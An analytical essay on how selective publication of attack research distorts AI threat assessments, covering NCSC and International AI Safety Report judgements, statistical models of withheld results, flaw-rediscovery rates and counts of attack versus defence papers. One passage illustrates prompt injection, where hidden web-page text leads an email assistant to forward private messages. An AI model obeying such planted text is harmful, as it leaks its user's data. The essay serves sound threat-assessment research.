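# How selective publication of attack research affects AI threat assessment

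## What an AI threat assessment is based on

A threat assessment is a judgement of which attacks are feasible, who would carry them out, how often, and how much damage they would do. In an AI threat assessment, AI is either the attacker's tool or the target. Government agencies write these assessments to warn the public and guide policy, and AI developers write them before releasing a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

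Some assessors run their own tests, but nobody can test everything, so they rely heavily on other people's published work. People who study attacks do not publish everything. A security researcher may not disclose a flaw until the manufacturer has fixed it, and a company may release a test score without the test. Selective publication means that some kinds of result are more likely to be published than others. Unpublished results may therefore differ systematically from the ones an assessor can read.

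### Basic terms

Research is offensive if its main contribution is a way to attack a system or cause harm, or a demonstration that such a method works. It is defensive if its main contribution is preventing, detecting or limiting attacks. For example, showing that a popular bicycle lock can be opened with a strip of tin is offensive research, while redesigning the lock to prevent this is defensive research. Many papers do both. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026), a position paper based on a count of the literature, therefore labels each paper by its dominant contribution, or as "Other" if none clearly dominates.

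Dual-use research can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A program that checks an office's computers for missing updates helps the person who maintains them, but it would also give an intruder a list of ways in. Similarly, Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that in the autumn of 2026 attackers had taken up AI-driven hacking software designed for red-teaming, which is authorised testing in which people or models play the attacker.

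A threat model is the stated set of assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. For example, a family that locks the front door but leaves a spare key with the neighbours is assuming that the threat is a passing thief and not the neighbours. Published results are hard to interpret without a threat model. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI systems' success at finding flaws in source code they can read does not reliably carry over to settings where the attacker cannot see the code. A paper about readable code is therefore weak evidence about an outsider breaking into a bank whose code they cannot see, even though "AI finds software flaws" would be a fair headline in both cases.

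Attacks on AI target a model, for example by making it misclassify something or leak data, while in attacks using AI the model is a tool against something else. Prompt injection is an attack on AI in which, for example, hidden text on a web page tricks someone's email assistant into forwarding private messages. A fraudster who has a chatbot write a convincing letter that claims to be from the victim's bank is carrying out an attack using AI. The research literatures are largely separate, but one kind of attack can make another easier. For instance, an intruder who takes over an AI system that helps guard a company's network has also weakened the security of everything the system protects.

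### The estimates inside an assessment

A threat assessment is based on four estimates: whether the attack is feasible, who has the means to carry it out, who wants to, and how good the defences are. The last three hardly matter if the attack does not work at all, but otherwise they combine roughly by multiplication.

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 groups have the means to run a certain attack, 1% of them want to, each of those tries ten times a year, and defences stop 95% of attempts. That gives 1,000 × 0.01 × 10 × 0.05 = 5 successful attacks a year. If defences actually stop 99% of attempts, the total is 1. If they stop 95% but a cheap new tool has tripled the number of groups with the means, it is 15. The factors are not independent in practice, because attackers adapt to defences, but the example shows that an error in any one estimate carries over directly to the total. The public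 evidence for the four estimates varies widely in quality.

Feasibility has the most evidence. Researchers publish working attacks, and benchmarks (standardised tests) and competitions provide scores for AI systems. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software, as well as some that nobody had planted. Such scores need careful interpretation because most tests cover an isolated skill rather than a whole attack. Bengio and colleagues mention a system that placed in the top 3% of a high-school-level hacking contest but solved no problems in a professional one.

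Those figures date from 2025 or earlier, and AI's peak offensive capability has risen since. On 1 December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC published it because two models had solved the hardest hacking range, a practice environment for attacks, that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. That result is strong evidence about what is feasible, but not about how many attackers could get such a model or what they would do with it.

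The most direct evidence about the means comes from uplift studies, which compare how well people do a potentially harmful task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with and without AI help. Few such studies exist. Early ones in biology found either no effect or small effects that mostly could not be distinguished from chance, but they had few participants and used models that are now out of date. A later one, using models without the relevant safeguards, found that AI helped substantially on stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. Where there are no uplift studies, assessors have to infer the means from what is on sale or free to download. Underground markets sell ready-made AI hacking tools, and a survey of 375 biological AI tools found that only 3% had any safeguards. But the availability of a tool does not show how many people can use it, and some experts argue that a novice would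 still struggle to get the equipment and regulated materials that a weapon requires.

There is even less public evidence about intent, because attackers do not announce their plans. It comes mainly from incident reports and from AI companies' accounts of customers they caught misusing their models, so it mostly covers people whose attempts were noticed. Intelligence agencies know more but publish little of it. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. If that is right, AI changes the threat mostly through feasibility and means.

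Research papers and software makers' security fixes provide public evidence of defences, but that evidence is ambiguous. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, on the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, whose maintainers had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. That number could mean that the kernel is much more secure or that many vulnerabilities remain. It is harder to find out whether a given defence works in practice. Bengio and colleagues note that because incident reporting is scarce, it is difficult to tell how far AI developers' precautions reduce risk.

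### The NCSC's assessment to 2027

The NCSC, part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* on 7 May 2025. Tech Monitor reported that Pat McFadden, the minister who presented the document, described it as a declassified intelligence assessment. It covers only AI in cyber intrusion and leaves out influence operations. It uses phrases such as "highly likely" and "realistic possibility" to stand for set ranges of probability.

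The NCSC's judgements cover all four estimates. On feasibility, it thought it unlikely that anyone would develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027, and expected AI mostly to improve existing techniques. On means, it judged that in the near term only highly capable states would get the full benefit of AI, while most other groups would adapt commercial or open-source models. It expected criminal use to grow as AI spread through society. On defences, it was almost certain that AI would further shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first exploitation, which had already shrunk to days. One of its gravest judgements was conditional on defences lagging or staying as they were. In that case, it saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027.

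The NCSC described its evidence briefly, as a combination of classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and open sources, and named no individual source for any judgement. It also warned that AI was changing fast and that "technical surprise is likely". The classified material helps because it means the NCSC does not rely on the published record alone. But outsiders cannot tell whether a particular "highly likely" judgement rests on an intercepted conversation or a conference paper, so they cannot work out how much selective publication has affected it. A newer NCSC assessment from November 2026, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, looks ahead to 2028 and uses the same mix of source types.

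Evidence about actual attacks can be slow to reach the public, as events in late 2026 show. On 3 November, Martin reported that software makers were finding rapidly growing numbers of vulnerabilities, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements are compatible because the attackers the NCSC described were using weaknesses that were already well known, much as the 2025 assessment had expected. But the rise had been under way for weeks before the announcement, so anyone assessing the threat from public reports in early November would have missed it.

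### The International AI Safety Report 2026

The second example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, draws on evidence published before December 2025. More than 100 independent experts contributed to it, with guidance from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. Readers can trace its claims to numbered references, which they cannot do with the NCSC's, but the report depends on the published record throughout.

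Bengio and colleagues call the evidence base for AI risks "uneven". They describe it as robust for some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but dependent on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for others. Even in cybersecurity, they say, tests can err in either direction. A benchmark overstates a model's ability if the test questions were in its training data. It understates the real risk if the model fails at something a human partner would easily handle, or if the testers don't draw out everything the model can do. By adding supporting software, outside groups have reportedly got more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had found.

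It is also hard to tell how much AI has contributed to real attacks, and a rise in recorded attacks may partly reflect better detection. In one industry count cited in the report, data theft by ten major ransomware families (ransomware locks up a victim's files for money) rose by about 93%. AI may have contributed, but Bengio and colleagues consider its role there limited and probably secondary to other causes. They are much more confident that AI has contributed to phishing and deepfakes, where several sources describe attackers using it and the task is clearly within its abilities.

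The gap in public evidence is wider in biology and chemistry. Researchers who test whether AI helps people make biological or chemical weapons could break national security laws or the treaties that ban these weapons, so they often use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. They have studied chemical risks less than biological ones. Governments classify much of the relevant data, especially data on what states are doing.

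### How a result goes missing

Some of these gaps exist because nobody did the work, some because people did it and kept it private, and some because people published a result without the details anyone else would need to check it.

Some research has never been done, including many of the weapons experiments that the law discourages. In these cases, there are no unpublished results for a better-connected assessor to obtain. Attackers may not know the answer either, or they may find out by trying. An assessor can only get the answer if someone does the research or something close to it.

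Some results are known but kept private. A government may hold them as classified intelligence, and an AI company may hold internal evaluations that it considers proprietary or too sensitive to release. Researchers sometimes withhold results too, as they did with certain cryptographic results in 2026. Insiders can then make better decisions than the public record would support, while everyone else works from an estimate that the insiders know to be wrong. Outsiders can have difficulty telling whether a result is private or does not exist. For example, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, had jointly funded an uplift study whose results were still unreported when Bengio and colleagues wrote, and an assessor at that point could not know whether the delay meant anything.

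Assessors also have trouble weighing a result published without its details. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion. To judge that figure, an assessor would want to know how the company measured effort and what the remaining 10–20% involved. Red-team findings are similarly hard to judge because they depend on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack it runs and what tools the model has. If a company publishes only that its red team found nothing serious, an assessor can't tell whether the danger is small or the search was too short to find it.

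### The direction of the error

The direction of these errors is unclear. If most withheld results are attacks that work, assessments will tend to be too low. They could also be too high. In research on attacks against AI models, for example, attack papers outnumber defence papers, and an assessor who reads mainly about attacks, some of them demonstrated under assumptions that favour the attacker, may underrate the defences. Or assessors may judge the overall level of threat about right but rank the threats wrongly, giving too much weight to well-documented ones and too little to those that are hard to study or rarely written about. Bengio and colleagues write that it is unclear whether biological and chemical evaluations under- or overestimate the risk. The direction of error may differ between software flaws, pathogens and attacks on AI models, because the people who work on each have different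 reasons for publishing or withholding results.

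## How selective publication biases an estimate

Selective publication can push an estimate in either direction, as a simple model shows. The model divides the working attack methods in a field into classes. Class i contains N_i methods, and the people who know a method in that class publish it with probability p_i, so the public record holds about N_i × p_i of them. The threat depends on N_i, but an assessor who relies on the record can count only N_i × p_i.

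### When researchers withhold methods

Suppose there are 40 working methods for stealing passwords and 60 for sabotaging factory machinery. Researchers publish a password method with probability 0.8, because websites can usually fix a flaw within days. They publish a sabotage method with probability 0.2, because a factory may run the same controller for twenty years. The published record then contains 32 password methods and 12 sabotage methods. An assessor who treats this record as complete counts 44 methods instead of 100, and concludes that password theft makes up 73% of the threat when it makes up 40%.

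An assessor who knows the probabilities can correct the estimate by dividing each count by its p_i. But nobody keeps a public register of unpublished attacks, so in practice the assessor has to guess the probabilities.

| | Password theft | Factory sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Working methods | 40 | 60 |
| Probability of publication | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Methods in the record | 32 | 12 |
| Estimate with the right probabilities | 40 | 60 |
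| Estimate if the assessor guesses 0.4 for sabotage | 40 | 30 |

Guessing twice the true publication rate for one threat halves its estimate, which in this example also puts the two threats in the wrong order. Ranking the threats takes less knowledge than counting them, because it is enough to know that password methods are four times as likely to be published as the other methods. An assessor who guesses publication rates of 0.4 and 0.1 gets estimates of 80 and 120, which are both double the true numbers but keep the correct 40:60 ratio.

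Dividing the published count by the probability of publication does not help when a class of methods is rarely published. If researchers published sabotage methods with probability 0.02, the record would contain about one of the 60 on average, and nearly a third of the time it would contain none. With none published, the corrected estimate would still be zero, and the assessor might not learn that the class exists. The correction also assumes that the published methods are typical of their class. If researchers publish the 12 mildest sabotage methods and withhold the 48 worst, an assessor could get the count exactly right and still badly underestimate the damage.

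In an article published by USENIX (2019), Dan Geer estimated how many new software exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) appear in the wild each year. Geer's other assumptions implied about 200,000 newly weaponised flaws a year. With no data on how many of these ever come to public attention, Geer assumed half, calling this a "maximum ignorance" assumption, and arrived at 100,000. Assuming 10% would have given 20,000.

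### When researchers withhold failures

So far the missing results have been successful attacks, but failed attacks can also go unpublished. Suppose a team tries to break into a bank's login system 20 times and succeeds twice, a success rate of 10%. If the team publishes only the two successes, readers see an apparent success rate of 100%. The bias is large even when some failures are published. If the team publishes 90% of its successes and 10% of its failures, the record will contain on average 1.8 of each, and the attack will seem to work half the time.

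Reports of AI systems finding software flaws can have a similar bias. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that a report listing only confirmed flaws hides how much failed searching went into finding them, and that reports should also give the number of runs and the number of rejected candidates.

Withholding methods therefore lowers an estimate of the threat, while withholding failures raises it, and both can happen at once. Suppose each of the 100 methods in the example works one time in ten. Attackers who try each method once will succeed about 10 times. An assessor who has seen only the successes of 44 methods will expect 44 successes. The missing methods cut the estimate by more than half, but the missing failures multiplied it by ten. The two errors cancel only if the share of methods that researchers publish equals the success rate, and there is no reason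 to expect that.

### Allowing for what is missing

It seems reasonable to expect that an assessor who knows researchers withhold some attack methods will raise their threat estimate to account for the missing work and end up roughly right.

This only partly works. Suppose the assessor sees the 12 published sabotage methods and believes that researchers publish between 10% and 40% of all the sabotage methods they find. The true number is then between 30 and 120. If there are also 40 password methods, sabotage makes up between 43% and 75% of the total. That range includes the true figure of 60% and is a big improvement on the 27% calculated from published methods alone. But because the range includes values both below and above 50%, the assessor still can't tell which threat is larger, which may be what they need to know.

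Knowing that failures are missing does not help much, because two published successes are compatible with two unpublished failures or with two hundred. If both methods and failures are missing, the reader may not know in which direction to adjust. An assessor who knows that publication is selective should be less confident, but needs outside evidence about p_i to make the estimate more accurate.

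### What silence reveals

Economists have a stronger version of the same objection, now known as the unravelling argument, in which readers infer withheld results from the fact that they were withheld. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set it out in separate papers in 1981.

In a hypothetical used-car market, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each seller has an inspection certificate that nobody can forge, and can show it or keep quiet. If everyone keeps quiet, buyers assume average quality and pay for a 50. Sellers with cars above 50 lose out, so they show their certificates. Buyers then realise that the remaining cars average only 25, so sellers with cars between 25 and 50 show their certificates too. This repeats until only the seller of the worst car keeps quiet. Buyers then know the quality of every car, although nobody forced the sellers to reveal it.

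If the argument carried over to AI, an assessor could treat a company's silence as bad news. A company whose tests found its model hard to misuse would want to say so, and one that said nothing would presumably have found something worse. But this inference holds only if the company has a result, readers know that it has one, and the company can prove the result cheaply and is free to publish it.

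The argument breaks down most clearly when sellers are not free to publish. Suppose a rule forbids half of the car sellers, chosen without regard to quality, to show their certificates. The silent cars now include good ones, so silence is weaker evidence of a bad car, and a seller with a mediocre car can benefit from staying silent. Unravelling stops at a quality of about 41. Sellers who are allowed to show their certificates do so if their cars are better than that, and the silent cars, including those covered by the rule, also average about 41. If the rule covers all sellers, buyers learn nothing from silence and go back to assuming a quality of 50.

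In attack research, outsiders often cannot tell whether an unpublished result exists. Where the norm is to withhold a whole kind of result, researchers stay quiet about trivial and alarming findings alike, so outsiders cannot infer from their silence how serious a finding is. It can also be hard to show that an attack works without giving much of it away.

Readers can learn something from a missing result when the company usually publishes it. If a company has published the same test for its last five models and omits it for the sixth, readers can reasonably wonder why. That case is closer to the car market than to a laboratory that has never published any attack results.

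### Estimating the unseen from overlap

One can estimate how much is missing without guessing p_i if two parties have searched the same territory. Ecologists use this method to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later check how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose one finder discovers n1 software flaws and another discovers n2, with m in common. If they work independently, the second should find about the same fraction of the first finder's flaws as of all N flaws. Then m / n1 is about n2 / N, so N is about n1 × n2 / m. If they find 40 and 50 flaws and share 10, the estimate is 40 × 50 / 10 = 200. Together they have found 80 different flaws, so about 120 remain undiscovered.

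The estimate depends on the finders working independently. Two finders who use similar tools will tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. If they shared 25 flaws instead of 10, the estimate would fall to 80, even if the true number were still 200. Finders who specialise in different things share few flaws, so the estimate comes out too high. The method also needs a fixed population and a reliable way to tell when two reports describe the same flaw. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), which applies the method to incomplete records of what AI agents did, sets out six conditions for using it.

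An October 2026 benchmark provides a known total against which to check the formula. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI models 265 real code changes, each of which had introduced a security flaw that somebody later found. OpenAI's GPT-6 sol identified 202 of the flaws and its older GPT-5.6 sol identified 148, with 144 identified by both. The formula gives 202 × 148 / 144, or about 208. Together the two models had found 206, so an assessor using the formula would conclude that about two flaws remained, when there were actually 59.

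Two models from one company are an especially bad pair for this purpose, but models from different companies also missed many of the same flaws. All eight models, from five companies, missed the same 23. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Yang and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was the difficulty of the flaws, overly strict grading, errors by the AI judge or shared training data. But when they ran one of the same models inside a more elaborate review program, it found six of the 22 missed flaws on which it completed a run.

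Even the benchmark's total of 265 includes only flaws that somebody eventually found and disclosed, so it leaves out any that nobody has found yet.

### How often human finders collide

Overlap also matters because an attack that one party finds and keeps secret can still become public if someone else discovers it independently and publishes it. Two 2017 studies measured how often different parties independently find the same software flaw, and got very different results.

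*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, drew on rare access to a private group that develops exploits. Its data covered more than 200 exploits for zero-day flaws (flaws with no public fix) from 2002 to 2016. The study estimated that, for a given stockpile, outsiders had discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws after a year. CyberScoop gives the figure as 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years.

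*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) instead used software makers' records of 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two different parties had reported it, which was true of 340 flaws, or 12.7%. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. OpenSSL had only 2 duplicates among 57 flaws.

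These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The original relied on Chrome's own "duplicate" labels, some of which marked repeat reports by one person or by Google's automatic testing system. Checking the records by hand lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each.

The gap between the studies is even wider over short periods. After three months, the rate was 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android, compared with less than 1% in the RAND data. Herr and colleagues disagreed with RAND's low figures and noted that its dataset was small and secret, with full dates for only about 127 flaws. But they attributed most of the gap to differences in the questions and the data.

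The RAND flaws came from specialists who wanted exploits that would work in real operations. Flaws that people report to software makers are much more varied, and probably include more that are easy to find. The two rates also measure different events. The RAND rate measures how often the public learns of a flaw that a private group is keeping secret, while the rate in *Taking Stock* measures how often two parties report the same flaw to the software's maker before it becomes public. Many of the people reporting flaws were looking at the same popular products, and the makers often paid for reports.

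Selective publication affects both studies. If a foreign intelligence agency found one of the RAND group's flaws and kept quiet, the flaw would still count as undiscovered, so the 5.7% is better read as a minimum for discovery by others. Software makers' records also leave out attackers, who do not report what they find, and people who find a flaw after the fix is out, who have little reason to report it. The records can be incomplete in other ways too. Two groups found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but the project's records credit only one of them. Other errors make independent discovery look more common than it is. People sometimes report a flaw twice under different names to collect a second reward, and researchers who follow each other's work are not fully independent.

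The RAND rate is the closer match for a secret stockpile. At 5.7% a year, a stock of 100 secret flaws falls to 94 after one year, 89 after two and about 75 after five, so outsiders will have disclosed roughly a quarter of them. This assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful. At a constant rate, outsiders would disclose 56% of the flaws over 14 years, well above the 40% that RAND measured, perhaps because they find the easiest flaws first. But Ablon and Bogart separately estimated that a quarter of exploits do not survive 18 months. The five-year figure is therefore a rough guide.

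It would be a mistake to compound the 12.7% in the same way, because more than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, and the rate soon levelled off. Compounding it over five years would give 49%, which nothing in the data supports.

In the invented example, researchers had withheld 48 of the 60 sabotage methods. At the RAND rate, others would publish about 12 of these within five years. The published record would then contain about 24 methods instead of 12, still less than half of the total.

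In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency, revealing part of a real government stockpile. Herr and colleagues note that someone else had already discovered one of five serious flaws in the leak. That would be a rate of 20%, but they advise scepticism because outsiders don't know what share of the agency's flaws leaked or whether those five were typical.

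### Overlap between AI finders

Both studies date from a time when people searched for flaws with conventional testing tools. Many more people can now find flaws. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI vulnerability research, the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, and 70% of the credits it examined went to people with no earlier credit, up from 51% in 2025.

People who receive flaw reports say duplicates are far more common than before. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel maintainer, as saying that reports to the kernel's security list rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years. Two people reporting the same flaw had "never happened before" on the list, but by April 2026 it happened daily. In *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Greg KH (2026), another kernel maintainer, wrote that different groups were reporting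 the same flaw within the few days it takes to fix one. In May, Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quoted Torvalds, the kernel's creator, complaining of "different people finding the same things with the same tools".

Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, is the only one of these maintainers who gave anything like a rate, and estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security flaws were reported to the project more than once. That is well above the 12.7% in *Taking Stock*, which also counted repeat reports. But it is one developer's impression of one project, and it presumably includes less serious flaws, which people may rediscover more often.

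Controlled tests confirm that AI finders overlap heavily on some flaws, but they also show that a single overlap rate hides large differences between flaws. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested ten small, inexpensive models on 95 flaws that their company's own AI system had discovered. They told the models which files to examine, which made the task much easier. In one version of the test, all ten models found the same 21 flaws and missed the same 11. Most of the 21 were in JavaScript or PHP, which are common in web applications, while nine of the 11 were in C, which is common in infrastructure software. Using different models helped a little. One pass from each of four leading models found 68 flaws on average, against 65 for four passes by the strongest model alone.

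An AI system had already found these 95 flaws, so the results are weak evidence about flaws that are hard for AI in general. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), a smaller test, gave a much lower figure. It used six flaws linked to Claude Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, and the best of three other models rediscovered two of them, even though the experimenters had told it where to look. Newer models would probably do better, but in May 2026 people using other models were still fairly unlikely to find a flaw discovered with the most capable one.

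AI models also find different bugs than people do. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, collected 2,457 software bugs, not just security flaws, that the maintainers of 20 projects had fixed over 18 months. They had AI models search the original code. Most of the bugs the models reported were real, but few matched the ones the maintainers had fixed. Within a given type of bug, repeated runs of one model typically overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes.

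This has a large effect on overlap estimates. One run of that model, GPT-5.6 Luna, produced about 2,770 findings, and 57% of them appeared again in another run. Treating the two runs as independent finders gives an estimated total of about 4,900 bugs. The same run found only 7.6% of the bugs the maintainers fixed, and treating the model and the maintainers as independent finders gives about 36,500. The smaller estimate is probably too low, because the two runs tend to miss the same bugs. The larger one is probably too high, because the model and the maintainers tend to find different bugs and some of the model's findings are not real bugs. An assessor who had only one of these pairs could not tell how far off the estimate might be.

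Widespread use of similar AI tools should therefore change which results stay hidden. If a public model can find a flaw, withholding it achieves little, because someone else with the same model may report or use it within days. No one has measured what share of withheld flaws AI tools would rediscover each year, but if it were a third, others would find about 42 of the 48 withheld sabotage methods within five years, instead of 12. The remaining six would mostly be methods that the common tools are bad at finding, and comparing those tools' results would provide little evidence that they existed.

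## Counts of attack and defence papers on AI

In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Youqian Zhang of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University found 644 papers on attacks against AI models and 518 on defences among the works that 16 reviews cite, or 1.24 attack papers for each defence paper. One might expect defence papers to outnumber attack papers if researchers often hold attack methods back. The ratio depends heavily on which reviews are included, and the count does not cover attacks that use AI.

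### How Zhang counted

Zhang drew the main sample from the bibliographies of 16 "systematisation of knowledge" papers (SoKs), which are reviews that organise the research in a fairly mature area, rather than searching for papers directly. Zhang labelled each cited work as attack, defence or "Other" from its title and the review's description of it, and checked the abstract if the label was still unclear. Zhang excluded "Other", which includes surveys, benchmarks and datasets, from the totals. A paper cited by several SoKs counts once.

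A second sample, of surveys on topics such as deepfakes and the theft of AI models, gave an average of 2.15 attack papers per defence paper. This is the mean of 15 surveys' ratios, and averaging ratios favours the side in the numerator, here attack papers. A survey with five attack papers per defence paper and one with five defence papers per attack paper would balance out, but their ratios, 5 and 0.2, average 2.6. The mean also omits a survey of machine unlearning (making a model forget some of its training data) that cites 14 attack papers and 68 defence papers. Zhang's appendix gives both counts for 16 surveys, which together cite 641 attack papers and 442 defence papers, a ratio of 1.45, although some papers may appear in more than one survey.

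### The effect of individual reviews

Two SoKs with opposite slants strongly affect the main total. One covers black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees only a model's outputs, and cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. The other covers certified robustness, meaning mathematical guarantees that small changes to an input will not change the model's answer, and cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. The table gives the ratio without them, based on the appendix's figures for each SoK, which still include duplicates.

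| SoKs included | Attack papers | Defence papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| Without black-box attacks | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| Without certified robustness | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |
| Without either | 596 | 396 | 1.51 |

Removing duplicates lowers the overall ratio of attack to defence papers from 1.40 to 1.24. The appendix does not show which papers the SoKs share, so the ratio without the black-box review can only be narrowed to between 0.91 and 1.20 after removing duplicates. The overall majority of attack papers could therefore depend on that one review.

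The typical SoK still cites more attack papers than defence papers. By the appendix's counts, this is true of 12 of the 16 (11 according to the main text). The median ratio of attack to defence papers is about 1.8, and dropping either of the two extreme SoKs barely changes it.

But the ratio in a review depends on what the reviewers chose to write about. Four of the surveys are about membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. One that focuses on the attacks cites 64 attack papers and 35 defence papers, while one that focuses on defences cites 17 attack papers and 54 defence papers. Zhang notes that the most attack-heavy SoKs are each organised around one class of attack, while defence-heavy ones usually focus on a specific defence. Zhang also acknowledges that citations in reviews show how reviewers represent the field,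 which may differ from the research it produces.

The labels can be debated too. Zhang counts tools for evading facial recognition as attacks because they defeat a recognition system, but someone who uses one to stop strangers identifying them in holiday photos would call it protection. The SoK on these tools cites 48 attack papers and 13 defence papers. Swapping its labels would lower the ratio for all 16 SoKs from 1.40 to 1.26. Other techniques are ambiguous in the same way. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026) reviews methods of altering data so that models learn badly from it, and recommends guidelines to help data owners use these methods to protect their data.

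### Differences between conferences

Security conferences and journals published 189 of the attack papers and 90 of the defence papers, a ratio of 2.10. AI venues published 332 and 297, a ratio of 1.12. Zhang also gives ratios for individual conferences.

| Field | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|
| Computer security | USENIX Security 3.50, IEEE S&P 3.00, NDSS 2.33, ACM CCS 1.95 |
| General AI and machine learning | ICLR 0.95, ICML 0.84, NeurIPS 0.82, AAAI 0.71 |
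| Computer vision | ECCV 17.00, ICCV 10.00, CVPR 4.64 |

All four security conferences published more attack papers than defence papers, so the reviewing habits of one conference probably do not fully explain the imbalance. Zhang infers a wider norm in security research that favours attacks. The ratios for computer vision are the most lopsided, but round values such as 10.00 and 17.00 probably come from only one or two defence papers each.

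Subtracting papers at security and AI venues from the totals leaves slightly more defence papers (131) than attack papers (123). These are either preprints (papers posted online without peer review) or papers from venues in other fields.

### Career incentives and publication norms

One of Zhang's explanations for the imbalance is that attack papers have a lower bar for novelty. Showing one new way a system fails is often enough for a paper, and every newly released model is a new target. For example, a surge of papers on membership inference against language models followed the release of the GPT models, many with weak evaluations.

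Attacks also face easier tests than defences. An attack can succeed by breaking one version of one model in favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and against attackers who adapt to it. In gradient inversion, for example, an attacker reconstructs private training data from the updates that participants send each other while training a model together. These attacks are often strongest when an update comes from a single training example, but a defence also has to work in more realistic conditions.

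Reviewers have some reason to be strict about defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a leading AI conference had accepted that year and got around seven of them. Those seven had seemed to work because they interfered with the standard way of computing an attack. A count of defence papers would still include all nine, so it can overstate the number of working defences.

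Cost also affects how many attack and defence papers are published. A laboratory can extract a neural network from a chip by taking physical measurements with fairly accessible equipment, but protecting the chip may require redesigning it. Companies that protect their models also have little reason to publish how. Researchers who reviewed attacks that extract models from users' devices wrote that they were "not aware of industry defense solutions" for several kinds of attack. Zhang points out that such defences may exist without appearing in the academic literature.

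Company secrecy is selective publication in the strict sense, because the defences exist but outsiders cannot read about them. Career incentives act earlier, by influencing which research is done. A doctoral student who expects an attack paper to get into a top conference and a defence paper to be refuted within a year may well choose the attack, in which case the defence is never built.

If companies keep good defences private, an assessor who relies on published papers will be too pessimistic. But if few defences are published because career incentives have stopped people from developing them, the shortage and the danger are both real.

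In an intermediate case, researchers finish a defence paper but conferences reject it. Some rejected papers would then remain preprints or appear in other fields, which would fit the 123 attack papers and 131 defence papers outside the main venues. But differences in topic could produce the same numbers. The best evidence would be counts of the attack and defence papers that each conference receives and rejects. Zhang's sample cannot provide these counts because it consists of papers that reviews cite.

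### Is the imbalance a problem?

Zhang considers two objections to the call for more defence research. The first is that attacks deserve more attention while researchers are still learning how AI systems fail, because defences built too early may be weak or misleading. The second is that studying attacks can correct exaggerated fears. For instance, a review of gradient inversion found some threats weaker than earlier papers had suggested.

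Zhang accepts this for some young subfields but not for areas such as membership inference, where researchers have been cataloguing attacks for years. Zhang also argues that a temporary imbalance should have narrowed as the field matured, whereas the gap between attack and defence papers opened around 2016, widened from 2017 to 2022 and was largest in 2021. (It appears to narrow after 2022, but Zhang attributes this to the time that reviews take to cite recent work.)

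The argument from the trend is weaker than it seems, because Zhang measures the gap as the number of attack papers minus the number of defence papers. In a fast-growing field, that gap can widen even if the ratio of attack to defence papers stays the same. For example, if a field goes from 12 attack papers and 10 defence papers a year to 120 and 100, the gap grows from 2 to 20 while the ratio stays at 1.2.

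The second objection is that enough defences have been published, and the difficulty is deploying them in real systems. Many slow a system down, reduce its accuracy or require new hardware. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026), on attacks that change as little as one pixel of an image, finds that many defences need much more computation, and describes defence research as "predominantly reactive". Zhang concedes that deployment may be the main bottleneck in some areas, but replies that private engineering knowledge does not give the field a shared understanding of what works. The objection matters to an assessor because a published defence offers no protection until someone installs it.

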